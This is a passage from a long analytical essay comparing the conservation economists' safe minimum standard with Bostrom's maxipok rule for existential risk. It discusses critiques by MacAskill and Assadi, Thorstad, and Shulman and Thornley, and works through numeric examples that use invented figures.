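Seidl and Tisdell call current ideas about what the safe minimum standard is, and how to determine it, "vague and controversial". The cost clause is easy to criticize on these grounds. If officials are free to decide which costs are tolerable, they can avoid applying the standard or impose ruinous expense to meet it.

The vagueness of the limit has mattered less than one might expect in the easier cases. A cent and a half per person is clearly below it, and the committee could settle Tellico and Grayrocks without a precise figure. A precise limit would have helped most with the owl, where the committee had to weigh real losses to timber workers against a real danger to the species, and its members disagreed.

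More precise wording might not have settled that case either. The Act's conditions are much more specific than the word "intolerable", and two members still dissented. Courts give meaning to vague terms such as "reasonable care" by deciding thousands of cases, but the committee decided only three under the ordinary conditions in its first 48 years, too few to build a body of precedent.

A government could instead announce a fixed limit, for example $50 million a year per species. That would make decisions more predictable, but developers could design projects so that the cost of protecting a species exceeded the limit, and the total cost for all species would still have no limit. A ceiling on total spending would fix that, but the government would have to choose which species to give up once the money ran out.

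Better wording of the cost test would not have prevented the two decisions that departed furthest from the standard. Congress had the Tellico Dam finished after the committee applied the test and refused an exemption, and in 2026 the committee granted an exemption without applying the test. A tighter procedure might have made a difference in 2026, for instance if it had required the defense secretary to show that no cheaper measure would protect the oil supply. But a later Congress can override any procedure that Congress creates by statute.

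Vague language is riskier in routine decisions, where officials apply it often and few people are watching. National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026) describes four rule changes the Trump administration proposed that would let officials weigh economic effects more easily when deciding on protections. Under such rules, an agency could weigh the cost before a case reached the committee, without needing five votes or a finding that no reasonable alternative exists.

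## Why maximize the probability of an OK outcome, and when does that mislead?

Maxipok makes no exception for high costs. Bostrom argues for it by multiplying a small reduction in the probability of catastrophe by the enormous loss a catastrophe would cause. Some critics doubt that the loss would be so large. Others accept its size but deny that lowering the probability of catastrophe is the only way to improve the distant future.

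### Ten thousand trillion lives

Bostrom borrows a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If the survivors of the first war rebuild, they still have nearly all of that time ahead of them.

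To put a number on the loss, Bostrom supposes that a billion people could live on Earth sustainably for the whole billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. A millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so reducing the risk by that much saves, in expectation,

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

That is a hundred million lives, from a change in probability too small for anyone to detect. Bostrom considers this his most conservative estimate because it ignores life beyond Earth. If people settle space and future minds run on computers, his lower bound is 10⁵² lives. He gives that bound a 1 percent chance of being right and multiplies it by a reduction in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He puts the result at a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His figures multiply to 10³⁰, but either number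 is large enough for his argument.

On these figures, even the tiniest reduction in existential risk may be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. Bostrom adds that the main effect of saving a billion people would almost certainly be to raise or lower existential risk.

The same reasoning makes delay seem to matter little compared with existential risk. If a good future would last a billion years, starting it ten million years late loses 1 percent of it. Raising the chance of never reaching it by one percentage point loses the same amount on average. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom therefore judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. That applies to someone who counts all future lives equally, but people alive now would die before such a delay ended and miss the good future. Bostrom returned to the question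 of timing in 2026.

The calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that it doesn't matter when people live or whether they exist yet. Anyone who sees no benefit in creating additional happy people will reject it. Bostrom replies that other moral views also condemn existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, thought people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, and many people feel a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. These views provide a reason to prevent catastrophe, but without a number like 10¹⁶ they can't establish that prevention outweighs nearly everything else.

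### Four kinds of existential catastrophe

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes, using technological maturity as the dividing point:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches it.
- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches it in a way that permanently rules out all but a small part of the value it could have achieved.
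- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches it with good prospects, then loses them for good.

By "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a future in which our descendants are no longer biologically human could still count as a success. Permanently preventing humans from changing in this way might even be an existential catastrophe.

Permanent stagnation can result from a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or from an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding. It can also happen without any disaster, if progress stops somewhat above today's level. Bostrom's example is a stable global regime that blocks new technology. People under it might live comfortably for millions of years, but Bostrom would still count the outcome as an existential catastrophe, because mature technology could have supported vastly more and better lives. He thinks a plateau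 is less likely to last over longer periods, since something would probably disrupt it eventually.

Bostrom therefore uses maxipok to argue for a path that will probably bring humanity to technological maturity in good condition, rather than for stopping at a safe and sustainable level of technology. He doesn't assume that the fastest path is the safest, because a civilization that acquires dangerous technologies before it has learned to coordinate may destroy itself.

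Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, but deciding whether a future is flawed takes a value judgment. One of Bostrom's examples of a flawed future is a rich civilization of machines without consciousness, where arguably nobody enjoys the wealth. He says a flawed realization must be "dismally" flawed, meaning it achieves only a small part of what was possible. By this standard, a future that achieves 95 percent of its potential is plainly OK and one that achieves 1 percent plainly isn't, but Bostrom doesn't say exactly where the line falls. Maxipok treats all futures on the OK side of that line alike.

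### Why it is only a rule of thumb

Invented figures can illustrate Bostrom's objection to maximin. Suppose one policy costs everyone a week's wages and leaves a 1 percent risk of extinction, while another gives everyone a week's holiday and leaves a 20 percent risk. The worst case under both is extinction, so maximin favors the second policy, which gives people a holiday first. Maxipok favors the first policy because it compares the probabilities.

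Those probabilities are hard to estimate, and Bostrom warns against trusting a very low one. Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their analysis contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the total risk is about one in a million (these figures are again invented). Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the scientists are wrong. This argument supports taking speculative threats seriously, but the chance of a mistake and the chance of disaster given a mistake are guesses too.

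Bostrom also gives an argument that depends less on counting lives. People may be badly mistaken about what a good future would be, so they should preserve the ability to find out and change course. He imagines a reliable genie offering humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that only looked good at the time. This argument resembles the economists' quasi-option value, except that people are learning what to value.

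Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb because people have moral aims other than avoiding existential catastrophe. He also allows that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain.

### A world government that makes things worse

The most direct attack on maxipok comes from the philosopher William MacAskill and his coauthor Guive Assadi. In a paper for the research organization Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, separate two ways of improving the future. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the future is worth P × K. The gain from an action x, compared with a baseline b in which the time or money goes to waste, is then

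PxKx − PbKb = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first term on the right is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Someone who follows maxipok looks only at Px − Pb.

MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone on Earth. Governments can form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from such an attack this century from 1 percent to 0. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilization 5 percent less valuable at all future times. If we ignore other risks and set Kb at 1, the gain is

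(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Forming the world government therefore reduces the value of the future by 4 percent, yet maxipok favors it because it raises the probability of an OK outcome from 99 to 100 percent. MacAskill and Assadi describe this as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse" in *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper.

Their verdict depends on the threat lasting only a century. If terrorists posed the same risk in every century, humanity's chance of surviving six centuries without the world government would be 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. The world government would then be slightly better, at 0.95. But a permanent government would be a drastic response to a threat that better vaccines and detection might remove much sooner.

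If the world government destroyed 99 percent of the future's value, the outcome would be a flawed realization, and maxipok would reject it. The rule misleads when permanent losses are large but not drastic, because it counts them as zero.

Maxipok can mislead because it ignores improvements to the futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe. If humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, making those futures 2 percent better is worth as much as cutting the risk by 1.6 percentage points. MacAskill and Assadi suggest looking for such improvements before "lock-in", when particular values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent. For example, governments could require regular reauthorization of treaties on the rights of digital minds, or temporarily ban claims to resources in space.

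### Are futures all or nothing?

Trajectory impact would hardly matter if every future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy, and they define it to include the claim that no action can move the future out of those two clusters. They quote Bostrom suggesting something similar, that the concept of existential risk is most useful when "likely scenarios fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories". MacAskill and Assadi examine three reasons for believing Dichotomy.

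Bostrom once suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would gradually approach the best possible course, much as a planet's gravity captures any object that comes close enough. On this view, a society that achieved 1 percent of the possible value would be good enough to eventually reach 90 percent. MacAskill and Assadi offer the counterexample of a dictator who rules forever, and who might learn what is morally good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. A society without a dictator could also fail to find out what is good, or find out and prefer something else.

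They also consider whether wealth would push people toward morality. Suppose a woman's utility is 1,000 ln(x) + y, an invented formula in which x is her spending on herself and y is her spending on moral causes. She spends her first 1,000 units on herself and the rest on the causes. With 2,000 units, she gives away half, and with a million, she gives away 99.9 percent. In a very rich future, even people with weak moral motives might devote almost everything to them. But the causes might not be good ones. For example, she might spend the money on endless temples to her god. Some selfish desires, such as the wish to live as long as possible, also may not fade with wealth.

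A second defense of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilizations would come close to reaching. Hardly anyone would trade a world of a hundred billion people living freely and happily on an unspoiled Earth for a 99.9 percent chance of extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something even better, which suggests that such a world is already close to the limit. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the limit would have to fall in a narrow range, low enough for most surviving futures to come near it but high enough that the present world isn't near it already, because otherwise there would be little to gain from a long future.

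Suffering causes a worse problem for this defense. Even if the value of adding people to a utopia may diminish, ten times as many people in torment seems roughly ten times as bad. If goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, futures can range from worthless to extremely bad, and making them less bad would be valuable even without changing the chance of extinction. MacAskill and Assadi note that there are about 10²² star systems within reach. If one happy planet comes close to the limit on goodness, even a minuscule chance that someone fills the other systems with suffering would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Promoting extinction might then be one of the best things to do, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

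The last defense accepts that value may be unlimited but claims that the best use of resources is enormously better than almost any other likely use. If it is 1,000 times better than the alternatives, a civilization that misses it achieves very little of what it could. MacAskill and Assadi grant that almost all *possible* uses of matter are worthless, but say we can infer little from this about the *likely* ones. Almost no arrangement of metal and glass is a working car, yet General Motors reliably makes working cars because its engineers are trying to.

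The evidence on how much experiences differ is thin. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. If pleasure works the same way, the best experiences may not be so extreme. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided on this defense.

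They think Dichotomy would probably fail even if the best use of space were far better than the rest. Different groups may control different parts of space, so the value of the future would depend on what share of space goes to groups that use it well, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. This objection is strongest if there are only a few groups. With thousands of independent groups, good and bad choices would tend to average out, and it would be harder for anyone today to change the average.

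Uncertainty also weakens Dichotomy. Suppose someone is split equally between two views, one on which every future is worth either 0 or 100, and another on which futures are spread evenly between those values. Half of that person's probability is then spread across the middle. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is too quick, because the all-or-nothing view could dominate the average if the best futures were much better on that view. They reply that the same reasoning would give more weight to theories with even higher stakes, however implausible, and that the expected value might have no limit.

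### Whether smaller changes last

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still defend maxipok by arguing that the effects of everything except an existential catastrophe eventually fade, since empires fall and values change over centuries. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if only extinction has lasting effects, the right goal is only the survival of a civilization of human origin. That goal is narrower than maxipok's, which also includes preventing stagnation and permanently bad government.

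They also doubt that the effects of everything else fade over time, because artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove the usual causes of political change. A ruler's successors often have different ideas, but an AI system that enforces a constitution could copy itself exactly and check the copies against stored backups. The vast distances between stars might also make settlements easy to defend, so the first division of space could last indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. There is no historical example of such permanence, so their estimate is based on what future technology might make possible.

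*Beyond Maxipok* accepts a roughly all-or-nothing picture but proposes a second aim alongside reducing existential risk. It holds that a great future requires so many correct decisions that nobody could reach one by luck. Reaching one would take what it calls good reflective governance, a way of making decisions that keeps improving itself. Once established, this process would tend to preserve itself, just as extinction is permanent. The essay argues against trying to set it up yet, because nobody knows enough about what it requires, and a mistake in its design could become permanent too.

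Much of this second aim arguably falls under maxipok already. Under Bostrom's definition, a pleasant future that achieves only a small part of what was possible is a flawed realization, so someone who follows maxipok has a reason to improve institutions before they become permanent. The disagreement with MacAskill and Assadi concerns only changes too small to make the difference between an OK future and a catastrophe.

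### What a rule of thumb has to do

Defenders of maxipok can also object that MacAskill and Assadi test too strict a version of it. In their version, which covers the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. "Near-best" might mean achieving 90 percent of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88 percent. A claim this strict needs a strict form of Dichotomy to support it, and a few counterexamples are enough to refute it.

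A rule of thumb can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. A household that always keeps three months' wages in the bank will sometimes miss a good investment, but it may still do better than if it judged each case separately. Maxipok should likewise be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules people could follow. It could pass that test on a weaker assumption than Dichotomy, for example that most changes able to damage the future permanently would destroy nearly all of its value.

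MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges" instead, meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. The world government easily qualifies. But applying the rule requires estimating how much better or worse a constitution would make civilization for millions of years, and people with different values will disagree even about whether the effect is good. Rival governments may agree more easily on avoiding extinction than on which institutions should last.

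This supports using maxipok to choose which problems to work on, but not as the only test of a particular policy. In the world-government case, the loss of freedom is a known and permanent effect of the plan, and we can see it without a complete theory of the future. Someone using maxipok sensibly would ask whether the extra safety justified that loss, which means considering K as well as P.

### Thorstad's smaller numbers

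The philosopher David Thorstad questions the 10¹⁶ lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts Bostrom's moral assumptions for the sake of argument and objects to the way he uses probability. A billion years is ten million centuries, and humanity has to survive every one of them to live all those lives. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of doing so is

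(1 − r)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

For this chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, r has to be below about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 percent, roughly 100,000 times higher. Even a reduction as small as 10⁻⁸ may require an enormous improvement in the safety of each century if it refers to the risk over the whole billion years, and people today can't do much about the risk a million centuries from now.

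Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* gives a simple model of what they can do. Suppose every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r, and people can reduce the risk only in their own century. If humanity survives this century, the expected value it gains is v/r. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f prevents a loss of that size with probability fr, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv

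Eliminating this century's risk would therefore be worth one extra century, whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent. A high risk makes catastrophe easier to prevent this century, but it also makes it more likely that a later catastrophe will destroy what people save.

We can apply this model to Bostrom's example. With a billion people living for a hundred years each, v is a billion lives. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, reducing it by a millionth of a percentage point in this century saves

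10⁻⁸ × 10⁹/0.2 = 50 lives

Bostrom's figure was a hundred million. Even if each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth only half as much as the present century.

The main way to restore the larger figure is to assume that the danger is temporary, an assumption Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, Bostrom's tiny reduction would save about ten million lives. If the 20 percent risk lasted another ten centuries first, the same reduction would save about one million. Bostrom gives reasons to expect the risk to fall once humanity reaches technological maturity. People living on many planets would be harder to wipe out, fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could help people foresee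 threats. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported.

But lasting safety can matter even if it is unlikely. Even with only a 1 percent chance that the risk falls to one in a million right after this century, the reduction saves about 100,000 lives in expectation. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that assigning a very low probability to surviving a billion years would be as overconfident as assigning a very high one. Thorstad's model is therefore too pessimistic for anyone who takes the possibility of lasting safety seriously. But it does show that Bostrom's figure depends on a forecast about later centuries as well as on the size of the future.

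Such a correction can change which causes deserve money. Thorstad reworked a published estimate of the cost per year of life saved by spending $250 billion to prevent biological catastrophes. One version put the cost at $18 to $50, well below the roughly $100 he takes as a benchmark for the best global health charities. Including a 20 percent risk per century from all causes raised the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. Counting only the reduction in this century's risk raised it to between $35,000 and $100,000. A government might still consider that a reasonable price, but a donor who wants to help as many people as possible would do better to buy malaria nets.

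### How much could a government ask people to pay?

Bostrom's larger numbers cause a different problem in politics. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the usual case for protecting the distant future "overshoots". They agree that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. But if the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, as the usual case holds, then governments should also impose extreme burdens on people now alive for tiny reductions in risk.

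American regulators value the prevention of one death at $7 million or more. At $7 million each, the hundred million lives in Bostrom's example would be worth $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. A government that took this figure literally would be willing to spend that much to reduce existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

Shulman and Thornley give more realistic examples. A government could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even a very small risk. It could build permanently isolated underground colonies whose residents would be ready to rebuild civilization. To pay for these measures, it would have to raise taxes and cut programs that do little to reduce existential risk, including Social Security and many kinds of medical care. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject such a government, and that longtermists,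 people especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences.

Shulman and Thornley instead recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. These imply that an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade. Shulman and Thornley propose measures such as vaccine research and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. If these measures reduced the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by only 0.1 percentage points, they would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, discounted at 7 percent a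 year for ten years, that is worth $646 billion.

The measures pass the test without counting any future generations, and about 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the argument is useful to someone who rejects Bostrom's moral assumptions or accepts Thorstad's lower figures. Its weakest number is the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a plausible minimum but do not derive from data. If the true reduction were half as large, the measures would fail the test under the argument's other assumptions, which are cautious.

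They also expect this policy to reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations, because the most effective measures pass the ordinary test and later ones add less. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and, if it does, a 10 percent chance that it causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 percent. Safer research that halves the first probability cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. An early-warning system that halves the second probability would also cut it by 0.5 points on its own, but by only 0.25 points if the research is already safer.

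Refuges are harder to justify this way, because they would save few people now alive but might allow survivors to rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley would count citizens' moral concerns as a benefit, measured by what people are willing to pay. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. But if they would give nothing, the government should not build refuges on these grounds, even if they would increase the probability of an OK outcome.

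## When do the two rules give different advice?

A government that declined to build refuges because its citizens wouldn't pay for them would depart from maxipok. It could still be following a safe minimum standard if the risk was already acceptably low or the refuges cost more than society could bear. The writings of Bostrom and the conservation economists imply a step-by-step procedure for each rule, though they don't set one out.

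### Two procedures

A government that applies the standard first decides what has to survive and how much safety is enough. It discards the options that fall short and chooses among the rest on ordinary grounds, usually by picking the one with the largest net benefit. Bishop and Scott trace this idea of a constraint "within which economic optimizing can proceed" to Ciriacy-Wantrup's book. If meeting the constraint would require more sacrifice than society can bear, the government drops it and takes the option that is best on ordinary grounds. Farmer and Randall describe the standard as a policy shift to "safety defaults", because the government carries on as usual until an irreversible loss threatens.

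Maxipok takes a single step. The decision maker estimates the probability of an OK outcome under each option and picks the option with the highest. If R(x) is the risk of catastrophe under option x, N(x) its net benefit and r the highest acceptable risk, the rules are:

- **Safe minimum standard:** maximize N(x), subject to R(x) ≤ r, unless the cost is intolerable
- **Maxipok:** minimize R(x)

Agricultural economists have long discussed similar rules for farmers who worry about a bad year. Atwood, Watts and colleagues describe several in *Incorporating Safety-First Constraints in Linear Programming Production Models*. Roy proposed minimizing the probability that income falls below a critical level, which has the same form as maxipok. Telser proposed maximizing expected income subject to a limit on that probability, which has the same form as the safe minimum standard without its cost clause.

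In one of the paper's examples, a farm can grow carrots, celery, cucumbers and peppers. The most profitable mix earns $77,996 a year on average but has a one in six chance of earning less than $60,000. The best mix that never earns less than $60,000 averages $65,818. If $60,000 is the critical level, a farmer who followed Roy's rule would choose the second mix, giving up about $12,000 a year on average to remove the risk. A farmer who followed Telser's rule and accepted a 20 percent chance of a bad year would choose the first mix, because its one in six chance is below that limit.

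| | Safe minimum standard | Maxipok |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | A particular renewable resource, such as a species | Humanity's long-term potential |
| Use of probabilities | Its advocates usually avoid them | It needs them, at least to rank the options |
| Cost clause | Protection gives way if its cost is intolerable | None, though Bostrom doesn't consider the rule absolute |
| Once safety is adequate | Ordinary aims decide | Reducing the risk further still comes first |
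| Who decides | Society, through a public process | Anyone acting on behalf of humanity as a whole |

Under the safe minimum standard, a society can pursue its other goals once the resource is secure, whereas maxipok sets no level of safety that counts as adequate. Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper, quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, that minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for people who want the greatest total well-being.

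The rules also address different people. Randall's extraordinary decision process is a matter for society as a whole, whereas Bostrom wrote for altruists choosing where to direct their efforts. He didn't say whose estimate should count when people disagree. This omission matters far more when a government plans to impose the cost on everyone than when a donor is choosing a charity.

### Three options

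Suppose a society can do nothing about some danger (option A), take a cheap precaution (B) or take a very expensive one (C). It treats a risk of 0.5 percent or less as safe and will tolerate a cost of up to 20 percent of its consumption. Its economists value each percentage point of risk averted at 10 percent of consumption. All these figures are invented, and the last three columns are percentages of consumption:

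| Option | Risk of catastrophe | Cost | Value of risk averted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5% | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| C | 0.4% | 30 | 16 | −14 |

The rules' advice depends on which options are available and on what C costs:

| Options available | Cost-benefit analysis | Safe minimum standard | Maxipok |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, with C costing 30% | B | B | C |
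| A and C, with C costing 18% | A | C | C |
| A and C, with C costing 30% | A | A | C |

With all three options available, B and C are both safe enough and B has the larger net benefit, so the safe minimum standard and cost-benefit analysis both select B. Maxipok selects C because its risk is 0.4 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for B, even though that reduction of 0.1 percentage points costs 29 percent of consumption.

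If B is unavailable and C costs 18 percent, slightly more than the 16 percent economists think it is worth, cost-benefit analysis favors doing nothing. The standard favors C because it is the only safe option and its cost is tolerable. If the cost of C returns to 30 percent, it exceeds the limit, so the standard no longer requires C and the society does nothing. Maxipok still favors C.

In the choice between A and C, the standard differs from cost-benefit analysis only when C costs between 16 and 20 percent. This range depends on the example's measure of cost, which counts all the consumption people give up. Under Crowards's net measure, the society would first subtract the 16 percent that the extra safety is worth, so it would choose C as long as C cost less than 36 percent. The standard would then agree with maxipok at a cost of 30 percent.

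The disagreement between cost-benefit analysis and maxipok over B and C is partly about how much the future is worth. Economists would prefer C to B if they valued each percentage point of risk at more than 290 percent of consumption instead of 10 percent. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's estimate of the value of the future would use a figure far above 290 percent, so their cost-benefit analysis would favor C too.

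A supporter of maxipok could also doubt the 0.4 percent figure. A 30 percent fall in living standards might cause unrest or war, and if this added more than a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, B would be the safer choice. Bostrom warns that governments could use speculative threats to justify aggression or oppressive security agencies, and that clumsy precautions could easily increase existential risk overall. A follower of maxipok therefore has to consider a precaution's cost, but only because that cost could change the probability of catastrophe.

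The standard has a different weakness, its sharp line between safe and unsafe. Suppose that B's risk is 0.51 percent and C costs 19 percent. B now narrowly fails the standard, C passes at a tolerable cost, and the society pays an extra 18 percent of consumption to reduce its risk by about a tenth of a percentage point. Officials who used the standard as a soft constraint would at least see that cost before deciding.

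The line can also leave people with too little protection. Suppose B is unavailable, C costs 30 percent of consumption, and a new option D would cut the risk from 2 percent to 0.8 percent at a cost of 13 percent. D isn't safe enough to meet the standard and C is too expensive, so society drops the standard and falls back on cost-benefit analysis. That analysis rejects D because the reduction in risk is worth only 12 percent. A society that was willing to spend 20 percent on safety ends up spending nothing, although 13 percent would have removed more than half of the danger. The rule itself doesn't prevent this mistake, though Randall's extraordinary process might.

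This example uses probabilities only to put the two rules on the same scale. Writers on the safe minimum standard usually don't use them, and Bishop and Scott say the rule developed under an assumption of certainty about survival. Without the probabilities, experts would classify A as unsafe and B and C as safe. The government could then choose B because it is cheaper, without asking whether C is slightly safer.

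Someone who follows maxipok has to ask whether B or C is safer, but doesn't always need precise figures to answer. If C is B plus a safeguard that can't backfire, C is safer whatever the numbers are. But if C replaces B's dangers with different ones, ranking B and C requires estimates.

### A permanent ban

In the three-option example, the same event is a catastrophe under both rules. Their advice can differ more sharply when a precaution meets the safe minimum standard but is itself a catastrophe under maxipok.

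Suppose a new technology might destroy something irreplaceable, and the world's governments can ban it forever at a cost of 5 percent of consumption. If people can tolerate that cost, the ban satisfies the safe minimum standard. But suppose humanity can't reach technological maturity without it. The ban would then cause permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe, so the probability of an OK outcome would be zero however comfortable people were. If allowing the technology carried a 10 percent risk of extinction and otherwise led to an OK outcome, maxipok would favor allowing it.

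Most bans wouldn't prevent humanity from reaching maturity. One country's ban on a pesticide wouldn't, and neither would a worldwide ban that a later generation could repeal. The ban would have to cover something essential, apply everywhere and last indefinitely. Bostrom suggests that constant surveillance, together with drugs or other means of controlling people's brains, might make a regime impossible to overthrow. He also told the Financial Times that it would be "a tragedy" if nobody ever developed superintelligence.

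Bostrom uses the analogy of a rocket to explain his objection to stopping. A rocket on its launch pad is in a fairly sustainable state, since it can stand there for a long time before the weather destroys it. A rocket in space can also coast for a very long time. But a rocket in midair is burning fuel that will soon run out. Using just enough fuel to hover would make its position more sustainable, but it would still crash when the tank was empty. It does better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. Bostrom concludes that humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory, meaning a path likely to avoid existential catastrophe, instead of a state in which it could remain for a while. He adds that engineers can work out the best rate of fuel consumption, but nobody knows how to minimize existential risk.

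The safe minimum standard requires a sustainable state, in which a government keeps the condor population or the soil above a certain level indefinitely. This makes sense for resources that renew themselves, because no finite supply runs out while the government does this.

The analogy depends on whether humanity is already in midair. Suppose, again with invented figures, that staying at the present level of technology carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each century, while pressing on to maturity carries a one-time risk of 20 percent and none afterward. Staying put gives the better chance of survival for the first 22 centuries. After 100 centuries, the chance of having survived is 37 percent for those who stayed put and 80 percent for those who pressed on.

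Bostrom thinks natural disasters are very unlikely to cause human extinction within a century, and that most of the danger comes from technologies people have yet to develop. A ban on developing them might therefore make survival quite likely for a long time. He would still object to it, because stagnation would also forgo the value that mature technology could create. The Earth may also become uninhabitable in about a billion years, and people without the technology to leave would die out then. Someone who doesn't think humanity has to achieve so much has less reason to object to a ban.

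Maxipok can favor a temporary ban. Suppose researchers could use the time to cut the technology's risk of extinction from 10 percent to 2 percent, but the ban has a probability s of becoming permanent. The probability of an OK outcome is 0.98(1 − s) with the ban and 0.9 without it, so maxipok favors the ban if s is less than about 8 percent. The ease of repealing a ban can therefore matter as much under maxipok as the danger the ban prevents.

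Ciriacy-Wantrup, who also feared stagnation, might not have welcomed a permanent ban either. But his rule protects renewable resources, so a government applying it would count the lost progress as a disadvantage of protection. If the government discounted future benefits in the usual way, progress lost centuries from now would hardly affect its decision. The standard could be extended to protect a society's freedom to change course, but someone would then have to specify how much freedom is enough.

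### When every option risks an irreversible loss

Not drilling in the condor sanctuary was a safe choice because a later government could reverse it. Some decisions have no reversible option. For example, a dam might sit above a river with two rare fish, one that needs cold water and one that needs warm water. If the operators release cold water, the warm-water fish will probably die out, and if they don't, the cold-water fish probably will. The standard requires them to save both. The cost clause doesn't help, because the obstacle is the conflict between the two species' needs, not the expense of protecting them.

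Atwood and colleagues' vegetable farm example shows the same difficulty more simply. No mix of crops could guarantee an income above $60,456. If a farmer insisted on a guaranteed $65,000, no plan would qualify under Telser's rule. Roy's rule would still select the plan least likely to fall below $65,000.

To choose between the fish, the operators need a way to rank unsafe options, which the standard doesn't supply. They could minimize the number of species they expect to lose, but that requires probabilities. They could use minimax regret, but that requires an estimate of each loss. They could also use cost-benefit analysis, which would probably favor whichever fish anglers like to catch. A public inquiry would settle who makes the decision but not what they should base it on.

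The people who depend on a resource may also be at risk. Randall's *On Intergenerational Commitment, Weak Sustainability, and Safety* (2020) examines a model by Barfuss and colleagues in which a community lives off a single renewable resource. Heavy use brings a larger harvest than light use, but only heavy use can make the resource collapse. Suppose people need 10 units of food a year, light use supplies 8 and heavy use supplies 15 (invented figures). With light use, the resource survives but the people starve, which Randall calls "safe but unsustainable". With heavy use, they can store 5 units a year, so two good years provide enough food for one year after a collapse.

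The cost clause deals with part of this problem. Starvation is plainly an intolerable cost, so the clause lets the community use the resource heavily and accept the risk of collapse. That is reasonable if the resource is likely to recover before the stores run out, or if people can find another source of food. If the resource may never recover, heavy use could also end in starvation, only later. The community then needs to know which policy gives it the better chance of survival. Maxipok applies the same test to humanity as a whole.

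Randall, a leading defender of the safe minimum standard, thinks each generation should ordinarily leave the next one at least as well off as itself. But he says a generation close to starvation may leave less if this helps it survive, because the first generation to perish "ends the game" for all later ones. Bostrom gives survival priority for much the same reason, though Randall adds that a generation's right to pursue its own survival is not unlimited.

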